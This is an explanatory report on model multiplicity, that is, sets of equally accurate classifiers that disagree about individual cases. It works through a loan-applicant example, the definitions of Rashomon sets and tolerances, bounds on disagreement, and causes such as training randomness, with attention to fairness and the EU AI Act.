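# Utility-based model multiplicity: sets of equally accurate classifiers and the fairness questions they raise

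## What does it mean to say that two classifiers are equally accurate?

Utility-based model multiplicity occurs when several classifiers reach the same score on a chosen measure of performance but classify some cases differently. A classifier is a rule that assigns each case a class from a fixed set. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, and a parole board might use one to sort prisoners by whether they are likely to reoffend. *Cross-model Fairness* (Sokol, Kull and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "utility" to mean measured predictive performance and calls the phenomenon "utility-based model multiplicity".

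Equal accuracy raises questions of fairness because two equally accurate classifiers can give the same loan applicant opposite answers. If the bank had equally good grounds for deploying either, the applicant's loan depends on a choice that accuracy does not settle. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) contrast the company that builds a system, which wants it to be right about as many cases as possible, with the person being judged, who wants it to be right about their own case. A claim of equal accuracy concerns only the company's interest, and covers less of that interest than it seems to.

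### Learning a rule and scoring it

A classifier uses what a decision-maker can observe about a person, such as income and credit history, to predict something they cannot yet observe, such as whether the person will repay a loan. Sokol and colleagues work with two classes, 0 and 1, where 1 is the outcome that everyone affected would prefer, such as a loan, a job interview or release on parole.

Developers rarely write such a rule by hand. They gather past cases with known outcomes, such as former borrowers labeled by whether they repaid. A learning algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for one that fits those cases well. One family is linear classifiers, which multiply each recorded fact by a weight, add up the results, and predict 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Another is decision trees, which classify each case through a series of questions. The developer chooses the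 family, and that choice limits which patterns the algorithm can find.

A close fit to the training cases is weak evidence that a rule will work on new people, since a flexible enough rule can fit the accidents of its training data. Developers therefore hold back some labelled cases for testing. Breiman (2001) describes a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. The project randomly split the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure, using 25,000 to fit its rules and 5,000 to check them. A decision tree correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

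Breiman calls the 5,000 compounds a test set. The literature on multiplicity usually calls labelled cases in this role a validation set. That term can also mean the data developers use to tune a classifier's settings during training. Sokol and colleagues keep the two apart by requiring a dedicated set for measuring performance, in addition to any data used for fitting and tuning.

### Accuracy and the errors behind it

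Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. For a classifier f and a validation set of n cases, where xᵢ stands for the recorded facts about case i and yᵢ for its true class,

accuracy = (number of cases i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

The chapter *Classification*, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, also defines accuracy for the whole population, as the probability that the prediction matches the truth for a case drawn from it. This probability can't be measured directly. The share of correct predictions on a validation set is an estimate of it, and a rough one when there are few cases. For example, if a classifier is right about 75% of all applicants, its score on a random sample of 100 will fall between 71% and 79% only about seven times in ten. Classifiers with identical scores on such a sample may therefore well differ in population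 accuracy, and a slight difference in scores may not reflect any difference in the population. For this reason, researchers often count classifiers as equally good when their scores are close.

The single number also leaves out which errors the classifier makes. *Classification* gives the case of a rule that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic in the coming year. Fatal accidents are rare, so the rule is almost always right, and it is useless for judging anyone's risk. To see more than the total, developers sort the predictions into a confusion matrix, a table of counts with the true class on one side and the predicted class on the other. For a lender it has four entries:

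| | Classifier approves | Classifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicant would repay** | true positive | false negative |
| **Applicant would default** | false positive | true negative |

Two common measures come from the rows of this table. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of applicants the classifier approves among those who would repay. It equals true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of applicants the classifier refuses among those who would default. It equals true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives. Breiman's chlorine tree had a recall of 95% and a specificity of 95%. The traffic rule has a recall of zero and a specificity of 100%.

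Which of these a developer should report depends partly on what the system is for. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". This category includes certain uses in employment, education and access to essential services. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy and refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural. They call the share of correct predictions "statistical accuracy" to distinguish it from the broader legal notion.

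### One hundred loan applicants

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example in which readers can check all of this by hand. The example uses 100 abstract training points, but it works just as well with 100 loan applicants who make up a lender's validation set.

The lender records two yes/no facts about each applicant, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each of the four possible combinations, or cells, contains 25 applicants. Applicants for whom exactly one fact holds, in cells (0,1) and (1,0), all repay. Those in (0,0) and (1,1) all default.

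No linear classifier gets all four cells right, and a few lines of arithmetic show why. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t, so that the lender approves an applicant when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than t. A perfect rule would have to meet four conditions:

- it refuses (0,0), so 0 is at most t;
- it approves (0,1), so w₂ is greater than t;
- it approves (1,0), so w₁ is greater than t;
- it refuses (1,1), so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

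The second and third conditions together imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition.

A linear classifier can therefore get at most three of the four cells right. Linear classifiers can produce all four ways of getting exactly one cell wrong. Classifier a approves anyone for whom at least one fact holds (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5). Classifier b approves only applicants in (0,1), using the rule x₂ − x₁ > 0.5. Classifier c is its mirror image and approves only those in (1,0). Classifier d refuses only applicants for whom both facts hold. Other weights and thresholds would give the same four patterns, but classifiers with the same pattern make the same decision for every applicant, so each pattern can count as one classifier. In the table, a plus sign means approval and a minus sign means refusal.

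| Cell (x₁, x₂) | Applicants | True outcome | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 25 | default | − | − | − | + |
| (0,1) | 25 | repay | + | + | − | + |
| (1,0) | 25 | repay | + | − | + | + |
| (1,1) | 25 | default | + | − | − | − |
| **Correct predictions** | | | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Each classifier is right about 75 of the 100 applicants, an accuracy of 75%. More careful training would not produce a more accurate one, because 75% is the maximum for this family of classifiers. A decision tree, which belongs to a richer family, can classify all 100 applicants correctly by splitting on x₁ and then on x₂. In this sense, "equally accurate" and "as accurate as possible" are relative to the rules a developer has agreed to consider. The example is also much simpler than real lending, where some applicants with identical data repay and others default.

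Equal accuracy does not make the four classifiers interchangeable for the lender. Their other measures differ:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Good applicants refused | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Bad applicants approved | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Recall | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A lender that mainly wants to avoid bad loans has a reason to prefer b or c, which approve nobody who defaults, while one more concerned about turning away good customers has a reason to prefer a or d. So once a lender decides which errors are worse, it has a reason to choose between some classifiers that are equally accurate.

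Classifiers b and c are still tied. Both approve 25 people, all of whom repay, and both refuse 25 people who would have repaid. Their confusion matrices are identical, and so is every measure calculated from them. Yet b gives its 25 loans to applicants in (0,1), while c gives them to applicants in (1,0). Someone in (1,0) who would have repaid therefore gets a loan under c but not under b. The same holds for a, which lends to those in (1,1), and d, which lends to those in (0,0), except that the applicants they treat differently would default.

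Sokol and colleagues make the same point with much more accurate classifiers. They draw 50 red and 50 blue points in a plane, and several straight lines that each misclassify two points, for an accuracy of 98%. One line gets two red points wrong, another gets one point of each colour wrong, and two others each get two blue points wrong. The first two lines differ from each other and from the last two in recall and specificity. The last two have identical confusion matrices, although they misclassify different pairs of blue points. If red stands for granting parole and blue for denying it, which of two borderline prisoners gets parole depends on the line the developer happened to pick.

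### Where the idea came from

Researchers usually trace the idea to the same 2001 article in which Breiman described the chlorine project. The article was about a division within statistics. Most statisticians, 98% by Breiman's estimate, assumed that a particular random process had generated their data, fitted an equation for it, and treated the equation as a description of how nature works. A small minority treated the process as unknown and judged a model only by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the minority, partly because two statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the standard checks, and reach different conclusions about the mechanism.

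Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people witness an incident and later report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. His simplest illustration is a regression, an equation that predicts a number from several variables. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and in general many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations, each of which would lead an analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

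He had also seen the effect in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman quoted an earlier statement of this observation by the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder, who wrote in 1989 that data often point almost equally to several models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) also notes this debt. Forecasters, as *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) recounts, have also long recognised that several models may be statistically indistinguishable in predictive ability. Rudin's main disagreement with Breiman is about his belief that accurate models generally had to be complicated.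 She argues that the Rashomon effect undercuts this belief, because where many different models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple.

The work described so far concerned explanation. Two equations that rank the variables differently may still make the same prediction for every person in the data, in which case the bank's choice between them affects nobody's loan. Marx and colleagues studied cases where the predictions conflict, which they named predictive multiplicity. They did so because developers now build many models purely to predict, in fields such as lending and criminal justice, where the predictions affect people. They suggested that if two equally good models disagree about whether a defendant will reoffend, a court may want to ignore the prediction for that defendant, or the authorities may want to abandon the system. A bank that uses one model's reasoning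 to explain why it refused a loan may be rationalising a decision that a competing model would have reversed. Marx and colleagues asked developers to measure and report such conflicts as routinely as error rates.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), the first systematic review of research on model multiplicity, found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme, 35% of which dealt with conflicting predictions. Researchers have not settled on a name for the set of equally good models, and call it a Rashomon set, a set of competing models, a set of good models or a level set.

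## How is a set of equally accurate classifiers defined?

Researchers use competing names partly because they are describing different sets. To define a set of equally good classifiers, a researcher has to decide which classifiers to compare, how to score them, which cases to score them on, and how close the scores must be. Sokol and colleagues' definition is a convenient starting point because they spell out each of these decisions.

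Let F be the family of classifiers under comparison and m the performance metric. Let X be the validation cases and Y their true classes. Then f(X) is the list of predictions that a classifier f makes for those cases, and m(f(X), Y) is its score. For a performance level ε, the multiplicity class is

F_ε = {f in F : m(f(X), Y) = ε}.

In words, F_ε contains every classifier in the family that scores exactly ε. A classifier that gets one more case right belongs to a different class. A relaxed version allows a tolerance δ on either side:

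F_ε±δ = {f in F : ε − δ ≤ m(f(X), Y) ≤ ε + δ}.

With ε at 85% and δ at one percentage point, the relaxed class contains every classifier that scores between 84% and 86%. Many papers write ε for the tolerance, but in this report ε always stands for the level and δ for the tolerance.

"Utility" refers only to the score m(f(X), Y), not to a lender's profit or an applicant's benefit. In the four-cell example, classifiers a and b have the same utility, although only a approves loans that end in default.

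### The family

Sokol and colleagues define a family as classifiers that one learning algorithm can produce from one fixed set of training data. The developer can narrow the family, for instance to decision trees no deeper than seven levels, or widen it to include steps before and after training, such as rescaling the inputs.

In the example with four cells of loan applicants, the classes depend on which type of classifier is allowed. There are 16 ways to approve or refuse the four cells. Linear classifiers can produce 14 of these patterns, of which four score 75%, six score 50% and four score 25%. Their class at 75% therefore contains a, b, c and d, and their class at 100% is empty. Decision trees with up to two questions per applicant can produce all 16 patterns. Their class at 75% is the same, but their class at 100% contains one pattern. Trees limited to one question never score above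 50%.

A very wide family makes ties almost meaningless. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) place no restriction on the family. They treat any assignment of the two classes to N recorded cases as a model, which gives 2^N models, and they acknowledge that a learning algorithm might never find some of them. With 100 recorded cases, such a family contains 100 models that are right about 99 cases, and each is wrong about a different person. Every person in the data therefore gets a different class from one of these models than from the other 99. Realistic algorithms can come close to this. Sokol and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns each new case the class of the single most similar training case. Someone could manipulate the training data to make this classifier give almost any chosen person either class while its accuracy stayed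 at 99%.

### The metric

Accuracy ties a, b, c and d, but other metrics separate them. Suppose the lender regards a wrong approval as three times as bad as a wrong refusal and scores each rule by its average penalty, where lower is better:

penalty = (3 × wrong approvals + wrong refusals) / number of applicants.

The table adds two crude rules that also belong to the linear family.

| Rule | Accuracy | Recall | Penalty |
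|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| b | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| c | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| d | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Approve everyone | 50% | 100% | 1.50 |
| Refuse everyone | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

Under recall, a and d are in one class and b and c are in another. Approving everyone joins the class of a and d, because it also finds every good applicant. The penalty separates the same two pairs but also changes the ranking, so that a lender that refuses everyone now does better than one that uses a or d. A new metric can therefore split a class, enlarge it, or change which class ranks highest.

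Classifiers b and c have identical confusion matrices, so they match in every column and on any other metric computed from them. To tell them apart, the lender would need a measure that depends on who gets the loans, such as the approval rate among applicants for whom x₁ holds, which is zero under b and 50% under c.

The choice of metric also matters with real software. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically train many models and pick the best. Across 28 data sets, AutoGluon's best model had higher accuracy on 24, while H2O's had higher recall on 25. For developers who want models that do well on two metrics, the paper defines a "Rashomon Intersection", the set of models that score close to the best on both. Among linear rules for the loan applicants, a, b, c and d have the best accuracy, while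 a, d and the rule that approves everyone have the best recall, so with no tolerance the intersection is a and d.

### The validation set and the tolerance

Accuracy measured on n validation cases can only take values that are 1/n apart. This explains a pattern in the data of Sokol and colleagues, who collected the scores of existing models on three data sets and counted the distinct accuracy levels. They counted again after rounding the scores to three and to two decimal places, their usual way of applying a tolerance.

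| Data set | Validation cases | Value of one case, in percentage points | Distinct levels, unrounded | Rounded to 0.1 point | Rounded to 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 69 | 1.45 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| German Credit | 100 | 1.00 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Adult | 4,885 | 0.02 | 185 | 57 | 9 |

On Credit Approval, neighbouring accuracy levels are more than one point apart, so rounding to the nearest point can't merge them. On German Credit, every possible accuracy is already a whole number of points. On Adult, a data set of census records, about 49 possible levels fit within one point, and rounding merges 185 observed levels into nine.

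A strict tie therefore means different things on small and large validation sets. If a classifier has accuracy A in the population, the standard error of its score on n random cases, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(A(1 − A) / n).

For a classifier that is right 75% of the time, the standard error of measured accuracy is 4.3 percentage points on 100 cases, so an exact tie there is weak evidence that two classifiers are equally accurate. On 4,885 cases the standard error is only 0.6 points, but the strict definition then becomes too fine, because it puts two classifiers in different classes when one gets a single extra person right, a difference of about a thirtieth of the standard error.

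Chance variation is a reason to allow a tolerance, but it does not determine how large that tolerance should be. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance large enough that the set is likely to include whichever model would do best in deployment. They suggest calculating it from confidence intervals for performance on new cases. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, treat accuracies as equivalent when they are "functionally indistinguishable", such as 97.8989 and 97.8990, and note that the threshold may depend on the context.

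Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) set the tolerance statistically in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,000 neural networks to classify medical images, in 20 groups of 50. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. They counted a network as equally good as the best in its group if the 95% confidence intervals around the two networks' error rates overlapped. All but two of the 1,000 networks met this standard.

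The result depends heavily on the amount of data. For one type of network, the best model misclassified 4 of 78 breast ultrasound images (5.1%), and the cut-off for counting another model as worse was 21.8%, or about 17 errors. With 1,712 images of blood cells, the best error rate was 0.7% and the cut-off was 1.8%. Part of this narrowing comes from the lower error rate, since the intervals also widen as errors become more common. Still, a rule of this kind gives developers with little data a larger set of "equally good" models, because it treats failing to find a difference as if it showed that there is none.

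The method also ignores that all the networks classified the same images. Only the cases that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong help determine which is more accurate. If there are k such cases among n, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two tied classifiers is approximately √k / n. For classifiers b and c, 50 applicants are such cases, so the standard error is about 7 points. With only four such cases out of 100, it would be 2 points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired comparisons, relies on these cases. When Lockfisch and colleagues applied it to one group of 50 networks for abdominal CT scans, only eight of the other 49 were indistinguishable from the best on the validation set. The interval method had excluded only two networks from the same group.

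Rounding can also group scores that are further apart than ones it separates. Scores of 84.6% and 85.4% both round to 85%, while 85.6% rounds to 86%. The ± version avoids this by centring the band on a chosen level, but two classifiers in the band can then differ by as much as 2δ. In both versions, a wider band combines classifiers from several strict classes, which allows more disagreement between their predictions. On Adult, the share of people who received conflicting predictions was at most 25% at any unrounded level, 35% after rounding to a tenth of a point and 50% after rounding to a whole point.

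The set also depends on whose cases are used for validation. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, study organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. Suppose ten banks of equal size do this and count two models as equally accurate if their accuracy is within one percentage point. Two models have the same accuracy at nine banks but differ by eight points at the tenth. The average gap is 0.8 points, so the models are equally accurate for the group as a whole, but not for the tenth bank. Heilmann and colleagues therefore define three kinds of set: one based on the average, one that requires models to be equally accurate for a given share of participants, and a separate one for each participant.

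### Ties on the data and ties in the population

The definitions so far are validation-based, meaning that classifiers count as equal because of their scores on particular cases. Sokol and colleagues contrast this with population-based multiplicity, which depends on performance over all possible cases. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) also gives separate definitions for the population and for a validation set, with the second serving as a practical estimate of the first. Developers can't determine the population-based class directly, because they don't know every outcome and infinitely many slightly different lines may qualify.

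The two versions can disagree. Raising classifier a's threshold for x₁ + x₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 changes no decisions for the 100 validation applicants, whose facts are all zeros and ones. But suppose the lender later records both facts on a scale from 0 to 1, and an applicant has 0.30 and 0.25. The original rule approves this person, whose total is 0.55, and the modified rule refuses them. The two rules may therefore differ in accuracy in the population, depending on how many such applicants there are and whether they repay.

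Sokol and colleagues call the set of possible cases on which members of a class disagree the disputable region:

D = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in F_ε}.

Here x ranges over all possible cases, including people the developer has never seen. A disputable region can therefore exist even if every classifier in the class is perfect on the validation set. For example, several straight lines may separate the red and blue points without error but classify the empty space between them differently. The family of classifiers influences the region's shape. Decision trees cut the space parallel to its axes, so their disputable regions consist of rectangles, whereas polynomial classifiers can produce much more complicated regions. A developer can find disagreements without knowing true outcomes by running the tied classifiers on new applicants and looking for conflicting predictions. For anyone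 in the region, the class fails what Sokol and colleagues call cross-model fairness, which requires all its members to agree about a person.

In the loan example, all four cells are disputable under accuracy, because in each cell at least one of the four classifiers approves the applicants and another refuses them. Once the lender adopts the threefold penalty, only b and c remain tied for best, and the disputable region shrinks to (0,1) and (1,0), where everyone would repay. A lender that chose by recall and kept a and d would instead have a dispute about (0,0) and (1,1), where everyone would default. The rule that approves everyone also has perfect recall, but it agrees with a or d in every cell, so it adds no new dispute. The choice of metric therefore affects which applicants have reason to care about the remaining tie.

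### Same predictions, different internals

Equally accurate classifiers can also differ without disagreeing about anyone in the data. Black and colleagues call differences in how models reach their predictions procedural multiplicity, and use predictive multiplicity only for models that predict different classes for some of the available cases. In one of their examples, two credit-scoring models make the same prediction on every point, but one model's decisions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. An applicant might object strongly to the first model even though switching to the second would change no decision.

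Black and colleagues regard predictive multiplicity as a special case of procedural multiplicity, since models that give different answers must use different rules. The converse doesn't hold, because two rules may differ only on unrecorded cases. For example, the loan rules with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 show no predictive multiplicity on the 100 applicants, but the applicant who scores 0.55 still lies in the disputable region.

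Some differences between models never affect a prediction. For example, a decision tree can test x₁ before x₂ or x₂ before x₁ and make the same decisions. Sokol and colleagues ignore such purely structural differences. Dai and colleagues go further and treat two models as identical whenever they make the same predictions on the recorded cases, so they would count the loan rules with different thresholds as one model. This makes counting easier but hides differences in predictions for people outside the data.

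Other papers use the word "procedural" to describe causes of multiplicity. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses it for the different choices developers make while building a model. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, applies it to multiplicity that comes from the limits of training algorithms or from deliberately restricting the model family.

### Rashomon sets and sets based on several metrics

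A multiplicity class can sit at any performance level, including a poor one. A Rashomon set instead contains the classifiers that do nearly as well as a particular model, or better. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start from a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict how serious an injury is. Their set contains every model in the family whose average loss, a measure of how bad its errors are, exceeds that of the reference model by no more than the tolerance. For a metric where higher is better, and with r for the reference model, this becomes

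R_δ = {f in F : m(f(X), Y) ≥ m(r(X), Y) − δ}.

The condition sets only a lower limit. Marx and colleagues use a condition of the same form, but they measure errors on the training data and compare each classifier with the most accurate one in the family.

An example with five imaginary classifiers from one family shows the consequences. A developer has deployed classifier R, classifier P is the best in the family, and the tolerance is one percentage point.

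| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall | Strict class at 85% | Relaxed class, 85% ± 1 | Rashomon set around P | Rashomon set around R | Within 1 point of R on both metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 80% | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Q | 86% | 80% | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| R | 85% | 80% | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| S | 85% | 60% | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| T | 84% | 79% | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

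The strict and relaxed classes leave out P, even though someone whom R refuses and P approves has a stronger complaint than if P and R were tied. A Rashomon set around R includes P, but mixes equally accurate classifiers with a clearly better one. Marx and colleagues avoid this by using the best classifier as the baseline, so none of the conflicts they measure arise because the baseline was worse than it needed to be.

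The best classifier is rarely known, however. Fisher and colleagues note that a set around any reference model in the family contains the set around the best one, as the table illustrates, so an imperfect reference makes the set too large rather than too small. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) requires only that the reference perform satisfactorily. Computing the whole set is generally infeasible for neural networks, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the best model in a trained pool as the reference. Training one more, better network can then push existing members out of the set. This can't happen with a multiplicity class at a fixed level, where membership depends only on a classifier's own score. But a multiplicity class may be empty, as the linear class at 100% is in the loan example,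 whereas a Rashomon set always contains its reference model if that model belongs to the family.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that most formal definitions are too narrow, because they fix the model family or the training data and judge models by a single measure of loss. In practice, developers also choose how to collect and prepare data, and they often care about several kinds of performance. Under their definition, two models belong to the same Rashomon set if, for every metric on a list, the difference between them is within that metric's threshold. A decision tree and a neural network trained on differently prepared data could therefore belong to the same set. S ties with R on accuracy, but the two are not in the same set if the list includes recall. Models in the same set exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a given amount in some further respect, such as their predictions,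 explanations or fairness.

Comparing pairs of models against a tolerance does not divide them into separate groups, as an exact tie does. For example, Q and R are within one point of each other on both metrics, and so are R and T, but Q and T are two points apart on accuracy. A researcher therefore has to choose a reference model or require every pair in the set to be within the tolerance. Heilmann and colleagues, who adopt the definition, build their sets around a baseline model.

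## Why do equally accurate classifiers disagree about the same person?

Accuracy depends on how many errors a classifier makes, regardless of whom they affect, so two equally accurate classifiers can be wrong about different people. When there are only two classes, exactly one classifier is right in each case where they disagree, since one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, while in the remaining cases both are right or both are wrong.

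### How far two classifiers can differ

Suppose each of two classifiers makes e errors on the same n validation cases, and they have s of those errors in common. Each then makes e − s errors that the other avoids. These are the only cases on which they disagree, so

number of disagreements = 2(e − s).

Take 100 people and two classifiers that are each wrong about ten of them, six of whom they both get wrong.

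| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First classifier right** | 86 | 4 |
| **First classifier wrong** | 4 | 6 |

The classifiers disagree about eight people. The first is right about four of them and the second about the other four. The split is always even when two classifiers are equally accurate, since any other split would make one of them more accurate.

If two equally accurate classifiers are each wrong at most half the time, the number of errors they share can range from zero to e. The share of people they disagree about can therefore range from zero to twice their error rate. In the loan example, each of the four classifiers is wrong about the 25 applicants in a different cell, so any two disagree about 50 of the 100 applicants, which is the maximum for their error rate.

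Marx and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers near-ties. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If a baseline classifier has error rate E and its competitor's error rate is at most E + δ, then

share of disagreements ≤ 2E + δ.

The bound can be loose. In one data set on rearrest, the baseline misclassified 32.7% of people. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound is 66.4%, almost four times the largest disagreement found.

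It also applies only to two classifiers at a time. With k tied classifiers, at least one must be wrong in each disputed case, so the disputed share can be as large as k times the error rate. In the loan example, that maximum is four times 25%, or 100% of applicants.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) studies neural networks that come from repeated runs of one training procedure. If the collection of networks is well calibrated, two of them disagree, on average, about as often as one of them is wrong, which is half the maximum possible rate. With two classes, this means each network in a typical pair makes about half of its errors on the same cases as the other.

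Calibration here means that the networks' votes match the true frequencies. For example, among cases where 70% of the networks predict class 1, 70% belong to class 1. To derive the result, suppose a share q of the networks predicts class 1 for a case. Two networks drawn at random then disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). By calibration, a share q of such cases belongs to class 1, so a random network is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is the same number.

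The four loan classifiers are not calibrated in this sense. For each applicant, three of the four are right, so a three-to-one vote is always correct, not correct 75% of the time as calibration would require. This lets the classifiers disagree about more people than any one of them gets wrong.

### What moves the errors

Equally accurate classifiers can make errors on different people. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this possibility to two losses of information. The recorded facts leave out much of what determines an outcome, and developers see only a finite sample of cases. Better data and algorithms can reduce the second loss, but not the first.

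When the data lack information needed to predict an outcome, classifiers can make different predictions for the same people with almost no difference in accuracy. Suppose 5% of applicants have identical records, and 52% of them repay. Approving them all is correct for 52% of the group and refusing them all is correct for 48%, so switching from one to the other changes overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. If 90% of the group repaid, the same switch would change accuracy by four points, and the two classifiers would no longer look equally good. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes multiplicity as prevalent in noisy prediction tasks such as recidivism.

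Marx and colleagues name three further causes: feature selection, a model family that does not suit the problem, and hidden groups in the data. The loan example illustrates all three. Four classifiers tie for the best accuracy because linear classifiers can't express the pattern. If the lender stopped recording x₂, each value of x₁ would cover 25 applicants who repay and 25 who default, and the lender could no longer tell these two groups apart. Every rule that used x₁ alone would then classify exactly half of the applicants correctly. Approving everyone would be as accurate as refusing everyone, although these two rules disagree about all 100 people.

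According to Black and colleagues, every decision in building a model may lead to a different, equally accurate model. Developers choose the features, the training cases, the type of model and the random numbers that start the training. Black and colleagues count only the choices made after a developer has decided what to predict. They treat that earlier decision, such as whether a lender should predict default or late payment, as a separate problem.

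Developers make some of these choices with little thought. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish intentional choices, whose effects the developer understands, from conventional ones, which follow habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. Most real choices mix the three. *Data as a Lever* (2025) argues that data preparation has received less attention than training, and that studying variation in only the model or only the data gives an incomplete picture. To separate the effects of the two, Frohnapfel and colleagues drew the settings of their decision trees at random in the same way throughout, while varying how much the training data changed by resampling cases, leaving out features or adding noise to them.

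#### Chance during training

Randomness enters neural network training through the starting weights, the grouping of training cases into batches, and dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates these sources, using pools of 100 networks in which one source varied and the other two stayed fixed.

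On the three tabular data sets, the networks' accuracy varied most when the starting weights were changed, so fewer networks scored close to the best. But those few often disagreed about more cases than the larger sets produced by changing the batches or the dropout. Set size doesn't explain this, because adding a classifier to a set can never reduce the number of disputed cases. Different starting weights seem to lead to solutions that differ more. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how many people they disagree about.

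Whether a classifier gets an individual case right can be close to a coin toss. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 60,000 runs of the same training procedure. Of the resulting networks, 36.2% classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. For either image, if two of the networks were picked at random, one would be right and the other wrong nearly half the time.

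The paper also helps explain how overall accuracy can stay so steady while this happens. It tests the hypothesis that each test case behaves like a separate biased coin. If case i has probability pᵢ of being an error in a given run, the variance of the error rate across runs is

(1/n²) × the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all n cases.

If each of 10,000 cases has a 10% chance of error, accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across runs, so almost every run is right on about 89% to 91% of cases. But for any two runs, one would be right and the other wrong on about 18% of cases, because they make errors on mostly different cases. The hypothesis turned out to be approximately true. Networks that happened to do well on one part of the test data did no better than average on another part.

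#### Flexible families and sparse data

A more flexible family of classifiers makes it easier to move a single error from one person to another without changing other predictions. Sokol and colleagues' classifier copies the class of the most similar training case. Suppose it classifies all 100 validation cases correctly. Adding one training case with the wrong class right next to person A makes it misclassify A, and its accuracy falls to 99%. Adding one next to person B instead makes it misclassify B, also with 99% accuracy. The two versions disagree about A and B, or 2% of the cases, which is twice the error rate of either version. A and B can be any two people in the data.

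A straight line cannot misclassify someone deep inside a group without also misclassifying the people between them and the line. One misplaced training case also usually wouldn't change the prediction of a classifier that took a majority vote among 42 neighbours.

Classifiers have more room to disagree when data are sparse. Twenty yes/no facts about each applicant allow 1,048,576 combinations, so 5,000 past applicants cover fewer than one in 200 of them. For the other combinations, a prediction depends on how the classifier generalizes from its training cases, and the validation set may contain nobody who would reveal a mistake. Sokol and colleagues note that the problem grows with the number of recorded facts, because every case is then far from every other.

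### When the data could have come out differently

All of the comparisons so far take a set of past outcomes as given. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, ask what would happen if the same borrowers had produced different outcomes. For someone with an 80% chance of repaying, the training data show only whether they repaid or defaulted. The lender sees one set of outcomes, and the same algorithm would have produced a different classifier from another equally plausible set.

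In one example, five points each have an 80% chance of being positive and five each have an 80% chance of being negative. The outcomes were drawn three times, and a linear classifier was fitted to each draw. The predicted class of four points changed depending on the draw, although their features stayed the same.

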